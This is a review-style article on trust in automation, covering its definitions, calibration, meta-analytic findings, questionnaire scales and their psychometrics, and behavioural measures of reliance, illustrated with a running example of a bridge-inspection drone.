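# Trust in automation: measuring it, calibrating it with cues, and planning around it in human-robot teams

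## What trust in automation is, and what it means for it to be calibrated

Trust in automation is people's attitude towards machines that do part of their work, such as autopilots, alarms, driver assistance, robots and AI advisers. It is a topic in human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering concerned with how people work with technical systems. From the 1970s on, the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might shape how people deal with machines, as it shapes how they deal with each other. Researchers have since studied it in cockpits, process plants, cars and military robots, mostly because people often rely on a machine too much or too little.

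Suppose a bridge inspector uses a drone that flies along the girders and marks where its software detects a crack. It finds 90 of every 100 cracks in clear weather and 60 in fog. The inspector can accept the drone's marks or climb up and look for herself, but she doesn't have time to climb everywhere, so she has to decide how far to trust it.

### Two definitions

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust between people in organisations, defined it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, extended the idea to machines. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either human or machine, will help achieve that person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.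 This is now the most common definition in research on trust in AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024). The 1995 definition is still in use, and *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) builds on it.

Whether trust is defined as a willingness or an attitude affects what an experiment can show. Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology in which experience and information give a person beliefs about the machine. An attitude is a partly emotional evaluation of those beliefs. It inclines the person towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See define trust as the attitude because many other factors affect the later steps, including workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on. A researcher who defines trust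 as the behaviour itself cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other factors.

Both definitions also require that the person has something to lose. If a second crew re-examines every girder, the inspector's trust in the drone hardly matters. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that studies of robots often overlook vulnerability. An experiment in which participants risk nothing may measure something milder than trust.

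### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is how much a system actually deserves trust for a given task, and perceived trustworthiness is the user's judgement of it. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the system or following its advice. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order, in which actual trustworthiness feeds into perceived trustworthiness, which leads to trust, which may lead to trusting behaviour, though any of these links can fail.

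On a foggy morning, the drone's detection rate has dropped to 60 cracks in 100. The inspector has flown it only in sunshine, so she expects it to find 90 in 100, and she trusts it. She still climbs, because the rules require a hand inspection that day. A colleague at the next bridge has watched the drone miss cracks in fog. He judges its detection rate correctly and does not trust it, but he is two people short, so he signs off on its marks without climbing. Anyone who recorded only who climbed would wrongly conclude that he trusted the drone and she did not.

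Studies have found such mismatches between reported trust and behaviour. Everett and colleagues point to research in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it. They also describe the opposite pattern in a cross-cultural study, where participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) summarises another experiment, in which people put moral questions to an agent built on a GPT language model. They rated the agent highly on trustworthiness but had little intention of relying on it in future.

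Trust is therefore a latent variable, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from evidence such as questionnaire answers, choices or bodily signals. Each of these is an imperfect indicator. Scharowski and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust.

### What trust rests on

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman found three bases for trust in a person. Ability is skill at the task, integrity is adherence to principles the trusting party accepts, and benevolence is good will towards that party. Lee and See match these with performance, process and purpose in automation. Performance is what the machine does, such as the drone's record of cracks found and missed. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. An inspector who knows that the software looks for sharp edges in a photograph can work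 out that fog will blur them. Purpose is why the designers built it. A drone designed to survey roofs may be excellent at that but unsuitable for inspecting a bridge.

People use one basis of trust to infer another, as the inspector does when she predicts the drone's performance from its process. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. If the inspector knows only the drone's record, one bad day removes her only reason to trust it. If she also understands why it failed, she can trust it less in fog without trusting it less in sunshine.

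Everett and colleagues separate performance trust from moral trust, the judgement that a system is ethical and sincere. Which kind better indicates overall trust depends on the system. In a study they cite of 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

Hoff and Bashir's (2015) framework sorts the influences on trust by where they come from. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including task difficulty, risk, and the user's workload and mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, first by reputation and then through use. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and colleagues (2017) call the framework the most detailed on how a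 technology's domain may affect trust. Domain does seem to matter. In a survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, respondents trusted AI more in healthcare than in human resources.

People who are disposed to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure how prone people were to complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores detected 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility worth investigating, that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

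### The diagonal

Calibrated trust matches the system's actual trustworthiness for the task. Lee and See plot trust against trustworthiness, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system merits. Points below it represent undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. A mismatch can close when the user's trust rises or falls to match the system, or when engineers change the system, for example by adding a sensor that works in fog.

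Drawing calibration as a line where trust equals capability assumes that both are measured in the same units, which they rarely are. A detection rate of 60 in 100 has no obvious equivalent on a seven-point scale of agreement. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) presents as a norm that trust should correspond exactly to a system's objective capabilities. In practice, a researcher can more easily show that trust moved in the right direction than that it matches capability exactly.

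Trust also needs to be calibrated to conditions, not only on average. Suppose a third of the cracks come up on foggy days, so that over a season the drone finds 80 in 100. An inspector who expects 80 whatever the weather is right about the season as a whole, but on every flight she trusts the drone either too little, in sunshine, or too much, in fog. Lee and See call the two qualities her trust lacks resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the inspector would trust the drone's navigation and its crack detection to different degrees, and with high temporal specificity, her trust would change with the weather.

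Specificity is hard to achieve even for people who know how accurate the automation is. De Visser and colleagues (2023) present an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants supervised four unmanned aircraft with automatic target recognition. Participants could accept an identification or check the image first. Either all four aircraft were accurate or one was faulty. Without information about accuracy, participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the aircraft. Participants who received this information trusted the faulty aircraft much less, as they should have, but they also trusted the three accurate aircraft less, and checked them more often, than informed participants whose four aircraft were all accurate.

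Overtrust and undertrust matter because they lead to failures in how people use automation, which Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is inappropriate reliance, in which people unwittingly violate assumptions the automation depends on. Disuse is the rejection of automation that could have helped. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) reports that the US Army sent an armed robot, SWORD, to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

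SWORD may not be an example of undertrust. If the robot really did move without warning, the soldiers' trust may have matched its trustworthiness. Non-use counts as disuse only when the machine is more trustworthy than the user believes, so identifying disuse requires measuring the machine's trustworthiness as well as the user's trust.

### Which factors go with trust

Hancock and colleagues collected 29 empirical studies of trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010, and combined the results of those that reported enough data. They used two measures of effect. The correlation r runs from −1 to +1 and shows how closely trust rises and falls with a factor; by the convention they followed, 0.25 is medium and 0.40 is large. Cohen's d is the difference between two experimental groups' averages, measured in standard deviations; 0.50 is medium and 0.80 is large. The table gives their estimates,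 with 95% confidence intervals and the number of studies.

| Factor | Correlation r | Experimental effect d |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | +0.26 (0.21 to 0.31; 10 studies) | +0.71 (0.53 to 0.89; 11 studies) |
| Robot, all factors | +0.24 (0.16 to 0.31; 8) | +0.67 (0.48 to 0.85; 8) |
| Robot performance | +0.34 (0.25 to 0.43; 5) | +0.71 (no interval; 2) |
| Robot attributes | +0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15; 5) | +0.47 (0.28 to 0.65; 8) |
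| Human | +0.09 (0.00 to 0.19; 7) | −0.02 (no interval; 2) |
| Environment | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20; 4) | +0.47 (0.23 to 0.71; 5) |

Performance, which includes reliability and failure rate, ranks highest in both columns. That is encouraging for calibration, since trust ought to follow performance. The experimental figure comes from only two studies, though they agree closely (0.71 and 0.74). The figure for human factors is much weaker evidence, because its two studies gave +0.01 and −0.88. Hancock and colleagues say a shortage of data may explain the weak result for human factors. They also treat the environmental correlation as indistinguishable from zero, although the interval in their table starts just above zero. Almost every study measured trust once, after a single interaction, so the figures describe trust at one moment.

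The row for attributes covers a robot's personality, its closeness to the user and its resemblance to a human. In experiments these shifted trust by nearly half a standard deviation, though a friendlier face does not help a robot find more cracks. Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and colleagues (2021), whose meta-analysis *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* covers AI more broadly, also found influences on trust that have no bearing on performance. They expect their results to help designers build systems that elicit higher or lower trust "as they require". Designers could use that knowledge to make users' trust better or worse calibrated.

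*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update by Hancock's group, confirmed the division into human, robot and contextual factors and found significant influences within each. According to the summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot factors still outweighed human ones, but some human factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction, now mattered too. The near-zero effect of human factors found in 2011 was probably due to limited data.

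### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trust in automation at all. Everett and colleagues quote the verdict that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense". On this view, real trust is a relationship in which the trusted party can be moved by good will or can honour a commitment. A chair can do neither, so if it collapses, its owner may be hurt and annoyed but cannot sensibly feel betrayed. These philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI, as they rely on a chair, but that calling this trust is misleading and perhaps dangerous.

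Lee and See concede much of this. They write that automation has no intentions, which is a particular problem for purpose, the basis of trust that corresponds to benevolence. But they argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway. Everett and colleagues focus on the second point, arguing that people treat AI systems as social agents, whatever trust ought to mean. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

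This reply replaces the philosophers' question with a psychological one: do people hold such an attitude towards machines, and does it help to explain what they do? That doesn't refute the philosophers, but the evidence on the psychological question is good. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, described by Lee and See, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others believed that the same controller was a human operator. Trust was more strongly related to delegation among those who knew the controller was automatic.

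The objection still partly holds for responsibility. Everett and colleagues warn that talking about trustworthy AI can distract from the developers responsible for a system. Using "trustworthy" to mean only that a drone merits trust for a given task avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't attribute character to the drone.

### From measuring trust to acting on it

If trust is latent and changes with experience, a machine needs to estimate it to help calibrate it. De Visser and colleagues (2023) describe a cycle in which the machine measures the human's state, assesses it and adapts. The drone, for example, might record how often the inspector checks its marks. Its software then uses a model of how trust changes to update the estimate, so a missed crack on Monday alters what the software predicts about her on Tuesday.

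The software can use the estimate in two ways. It can inform her, for instance by showing a notice that detection falls to 60 in 100 in fog when she seems about to accept the marks unchecked. It can also adapt the drone's actions to her trust, for instance by leaving the foggy span until the weather clears because it predicts that she will not check. Unlike the notice, which lets her judge for herself, the change of route works even if she never learns the reason for it.

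## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Calibrating a user's trust and planning around it both require an estimate of that trust, and the most common way to get one is to ask the user. Researchers have given people questionnaires about their trust in machines since the late 1980s. However, some human factors specialists doubt that trust is a scientific concept, which would mean that the answers do not measure anything in particular.

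### The folk-model dispute

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised their field for explaining behaviour with notions taken from everyday speech. Their main example was complacency, a common explanation when a crew fails to notice that automation has gone wrong. They argued that such folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large notion into measurable parts. They also argued that no observation could prove the models false, and that people soon apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. The same criticisms apply to trust, which is also an everyday notion.

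Suppose the bridge inspector accepts the drone's marks on a foggy day and misses a crack. If an investigator concludes that she trusted the drone too much, and the only evidence is that she accepted its marks, the explanation is circular. *The danger of losing situation awareness* repeats John Flach's warning about the same circularity in accounts of situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on how people perform.

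Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by pointing to a large body of experiments on trust, mental workload and situation awareness, and argued that researchers can measure each of these concepts. Critics answered that the volume of research proves little, because research based on a popular model will always produce findings that seem to confirm the model's concepts. In 2014, De Winter proposed a compromise in which researchers would define such concepts only by how they are measured, so trust would be whatever a trust questionnaire measures. But under that definition, a high trust score gives no reason to expect that a person will skip a check.

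The critics are right that counting studies cannot settle the matter. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need to measure trust separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and make predictions that could fail. Answers to different questions about trust should correlate in the pattern a theory predicts beforehand, and scores should drop when the machine gets worse. Most importantly, scores should improve predictions of who will rely on the machine beyond those based on its track record and the user's general attitudes, because otherwise trust would be just a label that added nothing to the explanation.

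### Four widely used scales

Bonnie Muir's 1987 scale, based on theories of trust between people, was the first for trust in machines. The full version has nine questions, according to *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a review of trust questionnaires, but researchers often use only four. Users rate how well they can predict the machine's behaviour, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with future situations, and how much they trust it overall. The score is the average of these ratings. Answering four questions takes a few seconds, so an experimenter can repeat them during a task.

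The most popular scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, appeared in about a fifth of the experiments that Razin and Feigh reviewed. It has 12 statements, which the user rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". To get a single trust score, a researcher reverses the unfavourable answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and then averages all 12.

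Jian and colleagues built their scale from words that people associate with trust and distrust, rather than from a theory of trust. They grouped the words by how closely people thought they were related, both for trust between people and for trust in machines, but the published scale uses the groups for trust between people. As Razin and Feigh point out, the groups differ. "Integrity" goes with "honour" when the trusted party is human, but not when it is a machine. An inspector who agrees that the drone "has integrity" may only mean that it is well built.

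Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale (2013) is designed for robots. It has 40-item and 14-item versions, and users answer in percentages. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) gives the sample item "What percent of the time was the robot reliable". The answers are averaged to give a score out of 100. Percentages partly solve the problem of units, since an inspector's answer of 90% can be compared directly with a detection rate of 60 in 100. But such an answer measures perceived trustworthiness, not trust itself. The 2026 study also used a second scale with items closer to feeling, such as whether the robot's movements made the person uneasy.

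Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust scores different kinds of trust separately. Its second version divides trust into performance trust (reliability and competence) and moral trust (ethics, transparency and benevolence). Scores for different kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot handed people ice cream either directly or after playfully deceiving them. The deception raised ratings of the robot's competence but lowered trust in it. *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025) reports a milder case. Patients exercising with a robot instructor rated it slightly lower on reliability (5.6 against 5.9) but higher on transparency (5.8 against 5.23) when it used a brain interface.

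### Reliability, validity and factors

A questionnaire is reliable if its results are consistent. That can mean consistent from one week to the next, but trust researchers mostly report internal consistency, which is whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others. The standard statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Razin and Feigh recommend at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. They also recommend staying below 0.95, because a higher figure suggests that the items merely repeat each other.

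A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. A questionnaire could have two sets of six items, with correlations of 0.6 between items in the same set and zero between items in different sets. Of the 66 pairs, 30 fall within a set, so the average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82. The questionnaire would pass the test for an established scale even though it measures two unrelated things.

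A questionnaire has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Twelve questions about the colour of the drone could be highly reliable without measuring trust. No single test establishes construct validity, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence. Scores should correlate more strongly with things that are theoretically related to trust than with things that are theoretically distinct from it. They should also differ between groups expected to differ in trust, such as users of a good machine and users of a bad one.

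Factor analysis tests whether the items have the structure the theory predicts. It treats the answers as the result of a few latent variables, called factors, and gives each item a loading, the strength of its link to a factor. If two items load at 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they instead load on different factors that correlate at −0.7, the expected correlation is 0.56 × −0.7, or about −0.39.

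In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher uses the data to decide how many factors there are. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor, then checks how well the observed correlations match that structure. Three fit indices are common. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and a perfect score is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's simplicity, and the standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR) is roughly the average gap between expected and observed correlations. For both, a perfect score is 0.

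### One factor or two

Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust correlated at −0.95 to −0.96. They concluded that the two are opposite ends of one dimension, so it seemed reasonable to combine the ratings into a single total. Scharowski and colleagues tested that conclusion with AI systems in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and plans before collecting data.

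The 1,485 participants, recruited in the United States, each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One of the two systems performed well and the other failed. The failing chatbot stated, for instance, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the 12 items, with "AI" in place of "system".

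Scharowski and colleagues then compared a one-factor model with a model that had separate factors for trust and distrust.

| | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for good fit | at least .95 | below .06 | at most .08 |
| One factor | .887 | .157 | .085 |
| Two factors (trust, distrust) | .952 | .103 | .051 |

The one-factor model misses all three cut-offs. The two-factor model meets two of them, though its CFI barely passes, and its RMSEA is still well above the limit. Two factors clearly describe the answers better than one, but still not especially well.

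Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, which is strong but much weaker than the original −0.95. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Jian and colleagues' participants rated words, while these participants rated a machine they had just watched. The −0.70 also pools people who saw good systems with people who saw bad ones, which strengthens the correlation because a failing machine both lowers trust and raises distrust. The averages and standard deviations that Scharowski and colleagues report for their four groups imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

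The scores responded to the quality of the machine. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it didn't, while distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. The results for the car were similar. So the scale passes one of the tests that the folk-model dispute calls for, but it was tested only with extreme differences in quality and with participants who had nothing at stake.

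The wording of the items could produce two factors even if trust and distrust were a single thing. All the distrust items are unfavourable and all the trust items are favourable, and people tend to answer negatively worded items differently, sometimes because they misread them. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that theory supports the distinction in the case of trust. They also found that trust was more closely related to positive emotions (0.41) than to negative ones (−0.32), while distrust was more closely related to negative emotions (0.46) than to positive ones (−0.17). However, the emotion questionnaire also consists of favourable and unfavourable items, so the same answering habits could produce this pattern. A better test, which they suggest for future work, is whether distrust predicts reliance differently from low trust.

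More recent results are mixed on whether distrust is the opposite of trust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) describes a questionnaire with separate trust and distrust scores, which correlated at −0.79. As one would expect of opposites, trust correlated with a general scale of trust in automated systems at 0.67 and distrust at −0.66. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (2026), eight items answered by 923 people split into trust and distrust factors with almost no overlap. But the distrust factor had just two items, both about whether AI can *intentionally* do something bad, and the method of analysis kept the factors uncorrelated. Someone can think AI incompetent without thinking it malicious, so whether distrust looks like the opposite of trust may depend on which kind of distrust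 the items describe.

### What a single total hides

Even if the statistical question stays open, adding all the items into one score loses information. Suppose two inspectors fill in Jian's scale. The first has flown the drone in all weathers. She trusts it a great deal but is also very wary of it, so her seven trust items and her five distrust items both average 6. The second has had the drone for two days and has no firm opinion. His trust items average 4 and his distrust items average 3.2.

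Reversing the distrust items turns her 6 into a 2 and his 3.2 into a 4.8. Their totals are then:

- first inspector: (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 52 / 12 = 4.33
- second inspector: (7 × 4 + 5 × 4.8) / 12 = 52 / 12 = 4.33

A drone that adapted to a combined trust and distrust score would treat two people with the same total alike, even though one may already know when to check its marks and the other needs more experience or information. Someone who knows a machine's strengths and weaknesses can be well calibrated while having both high trust and high distrust. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who happily uses a chatbot to write poems but double-checks every scientific reference it supplies. They advise researchers to report the two scores separately and never combine them.

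Separate scores still don't show what she trusts the drone to do unless the questions name the task or the conditions. For example, a researcher could ask her to fill in the scale once for clear weather and once for fog.

Scores on individual items can also show which aspects of trust have recovered, which a total score cannot. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, repeatedly gave Schaefer's 14 items to 30 people working with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on construction work. Trust fell when the robot failed and partly recovered after it apologised. Most of the recovery came from items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only in part.

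### Home-made and altered questionnaires

Many researchers either do not use a tested scale or change one before using it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate by Vereschak and colleagues that more than half of publications alter the items of a validated questionnaire. The change is often small, such as replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence", but what a technology is called affects how people judge it, and few researchers check whether the altered scale still works. Others use only part of a scale. *Intent-Handover* (2025), a study of robots that hand objects to people, used three of the five dimensions of Malle and Ullman's measure and left out ethics and transparency. That may suit the task, but the results do not cover all of moral trust.

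Researchers also commonly write their own questions. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of human-robot interaction studies, found that 26.5% of the papers used custom questions and 20.6% used validated tools. Another review, *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, found validated questionnaires in 24 of 47 papers on robots for older adults, but some of those questionnaires measured acceptance of technology only as a proxy for trust.

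In the fullest review of the field, Razin and Feigh collected 173 experiments published up to June 2021 and found 62 different questionnaires with more than two items. In a third of the experiments, the researchers used questions they had developed themselves. Only 17% of the questionnaires that treat trust as a single factor came with any analysis of both reliability and validity, compared with 54% of those with several factors.

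Razin and Feigh criticize the popular scales. They no longer recommend Muir's, which researchers have rarely tested; early experiments with it had as few as 6 to 12 participants. They rate Jian's as reliable but of limited validity, partly because its developers dropped words such as "competence", although researchers often use the scale to measure trust in a machine's competence. They give Schaefer's scale the same rating. She tested 630 people over six rounds, but none of her items had a loading above 0.7. Razin and Feigh prefer a 39-item questionnaire by McKnight and colleagues or, when time is short, Körber's 17-item one.

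Razin and Feigh also combined results from 15 studies to see how the parts of trust relate to one another. Most questionnaires measure similar things under different names. Razin and Feigh's capability-based, structural and affective trust correspond roughly to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's ability, integrity and benevolence.

All three correlated with general trust in the machine, with pooled partial correlations, which control for other factors, of 0.47 for capability, 0.40 for structural trust and 0.37 for affective trust. Researchers in robotics mostly ask about capability, and Razin and Feigh conclude that asking only about capability may be a mistake. The correlation between general trust and intention to use the machine was 0.63 after a correction for unpublished results.

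These figures are less certain than they look. Of the 29 relationships that Razin and Feigh examined, 15 come from a single study each and only nine from three or more. Most of those nine vary widely between studies. For capability, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.67, so its lead over the other two could easily be due to chance. The figure for structural trust, however, comes from five studies that agree closely.

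Razin and Feigh also warn that any questionnaire about trust can make people suspicious. Someone who had never thought of a warehouse robot as deceptive may start to wonder when asked about it, and the first item on Jian's scale is "The system is deceptive."

### New scales for AI

Researchers wrote the older scales for autopilots and process plants, and have recently built new ones for conversational AI. The new scales differ in how many factors they divide trust into. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) identifies four: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The same structure held across national groups and for both men and women, which makes comparisons between these groups more meaningful. Scores correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used generative AI.

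*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an 11-item scale derived from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's three bases of trust (ability, benevolence and integrity). Respondents did not distinguish benevolence from integrity, which correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged the two. They also form one factor in *Revisiting Trust*. The distinction matters when people judge each other, since a friend may wish you well and still break promises, but users may have no evidence for making it about a chatbot.

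A good statistical fit does not guarantee that a factor measures trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) found that three factors fitted the answers of 479 people much better than one. The three items for one factor, "transparency-grounded trust", state that the respondent would trust these tools more if the tools could explain how they work, explain their outputs or provide sources. A person who doesn't trust the tools at all could agree strongly with all three. The items correlate because they all express a wish for transparency, which the tools may lack.

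Experience may change the structure of trust as well as its level. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found two dimensions for trust before use and three for trust after use. The three matched Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. If people draw finer distinctions once they know a machine, their total scores on the first day and the thirtieth may not be comparable. But the difference in structure may come from the products, because people with and without experience rated different ones. In one phase, for example, those without experience rated a partly automated car and those with experience rated satellite navigation on their phones.

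*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the folk-model dispute. In its first study, 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed either well or badly. They filled in Jian's scale and said whether they would follow the system's recommendations. Trust was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that had performed well, a very large difference.

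McGrath and colleagues also predicted that people who generally trust other people would score higher on trust in the AI, but they found no significant relationship for any of the three systems. People who generally trust machines did score higher when the system performed well. These results show that observations can contradict claims about trust in AI.

They then tested whether trust scores improve predictions of people's intentions. They started with age, gender and education as predictors, then added general trust in machines and in people, then whether the system had performed well or badly, and finally the trust score. Together, these predictors accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in intentions for the car and more for the other two systems, and only the trust score remained a significant predictor. People who had read the same story differed in how much they trusted the system,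 and those differences were correlated with what they said they would do.

McGrath and colleagues averaged all 12 items into a single score, even though their exploratory analysis found two factors, with "I am wary of the system" loading on both. They also produced a three-item version for repeated use, which predicted intentions similarly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used this version to measure trust in AI answers, with the items "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable". All three items are worded favourably, so the short version cannot distinguish distrust from a lack of trust.

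The prediction is impressive, but both sets of answers came from the same form, a few minutes apart. Someone who has just agreed that she can trust an app is likely to say she would follow its advice, if only to be consistent. Participants also never had to decide whether to accept a real diagnosis or get into a real car.

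## Measuring trust from behaviour and bodily signals

Someone who says on a questionnaire that she would follow a machine's advice may still ignore it when something is at stake. Many researchers therefore watch what people do with the machine. Experiments usually record this anyway, and nobody has to stop working to fill in a form. But behaviour shows reliance, which can differ from trust, as it did for the inspector who trusted her drone in fog but climbed anyway, only because the rules required it.

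### Counting reliance

If a machine can run automatically or manually, researchers can record how much of the time a user leaves it in automatic mode, or whether she hands it a task she could do herself. They can also count how often she intervenes to take over and how often she checks the machine's work, as when the inspector looks at the drone's photographs before accepting its marks. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of research up to June 2020, mention an experiment in which each check took 30 seconds of participants' time. People may check even a machine they trust if checking takes no time or effort.

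When the machine gives advice, the simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. This can exaggerate reliance. Suppose the inspector judges 100 photographs before seeing the drone's verdicts, and the two agree on 80. She then switches to the drone's verdict on 10 of the other 20. Her final decisions match the drone's 90% of the time, but she took its advice in only half of the cases where they first disagreed. Some researchers therefore count only the cases of initial disagreement.

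For numerical answers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an inspector first estimates a crack at 20 mm, the drone's estimate is 30 mm and she settles on 24 mm, she has moved 4 mm of the 10 mm towards the drone's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. A weight below 1 does not necessarily mean low trust. If she and the drone are equally accurate and make independent errors, she should split the difference, which gives a weight of 0.5.

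Researchers also measure how quickly people respond. A quick decision to accept advice suggests trust, but so can a slow reaction to an alarm, because someone who leaves everything to the machine is unprepared to step in. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for reaction times. In another method, borrowed from economics, participants receive money and learn that any amount they send to a partner, here the machine, may triple. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, though it presumably also depends on how much participants like to gamble.

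Averages can hide when reliance changed. An inspector who accepts four of the drone's marks and rejects one has a reliance rate of 0.8, whether she rejected the first mark, before she knew the drone, or the last, just after it had missed a crack.

### Reliance without trust

Lee and Moray asked operators of a simulated plant how much they trusted its automatic controller and how confident they were in controlling it by hand. They proposed that people rely on automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. They also suggested that operators lean towards manual control and dislike switching, so a small difference between trust and self-confidence may not make them switch.

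Suppose the inspector rates her trust in the drone at 6 out of 10 and her confidence in her own inspection at 7, so she climbs up to look for herself. The next day she has a headache and her self-confidence drops to 4. She leaves the work to the drone, although her trust in it is still 6. Her lower self-confidence also makes her more likely to switch to the drone's verdicts and to move her estimates of crack length towards its figures.

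Workload can have a similar effect. An inspector with three bridges to finish by noon may check fewer photographs and intervene less because she has no time. Kohn and colleagues also mention evidence that operators with too little to do may check routinely, which could look like distrust. They cite research in which people relied more on themselves when the risk was high. For example, an inspector might check every mark on a motorway bridge but few on a footbridge, even if she trusts the drone equally on both.

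Kohn and colleagues therefore advise researchers to control for these influences and to collect questionnaire answers alongside behaviour. Answers and behaviour seem to be linked in at least one real workplace. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced rail signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes. Signallers worked quite differently from one another even in very similar circumstances. Groups that intervened to different degrees also reported different levels of trust, but only on some dimensions.

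### Relying at the right moments

A reliance rate also doesn't measure whether people rely on the machine when they should. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well people or instruments distinguish signals from noise, separates the skill of relying at the right times from a general tendency to rely.

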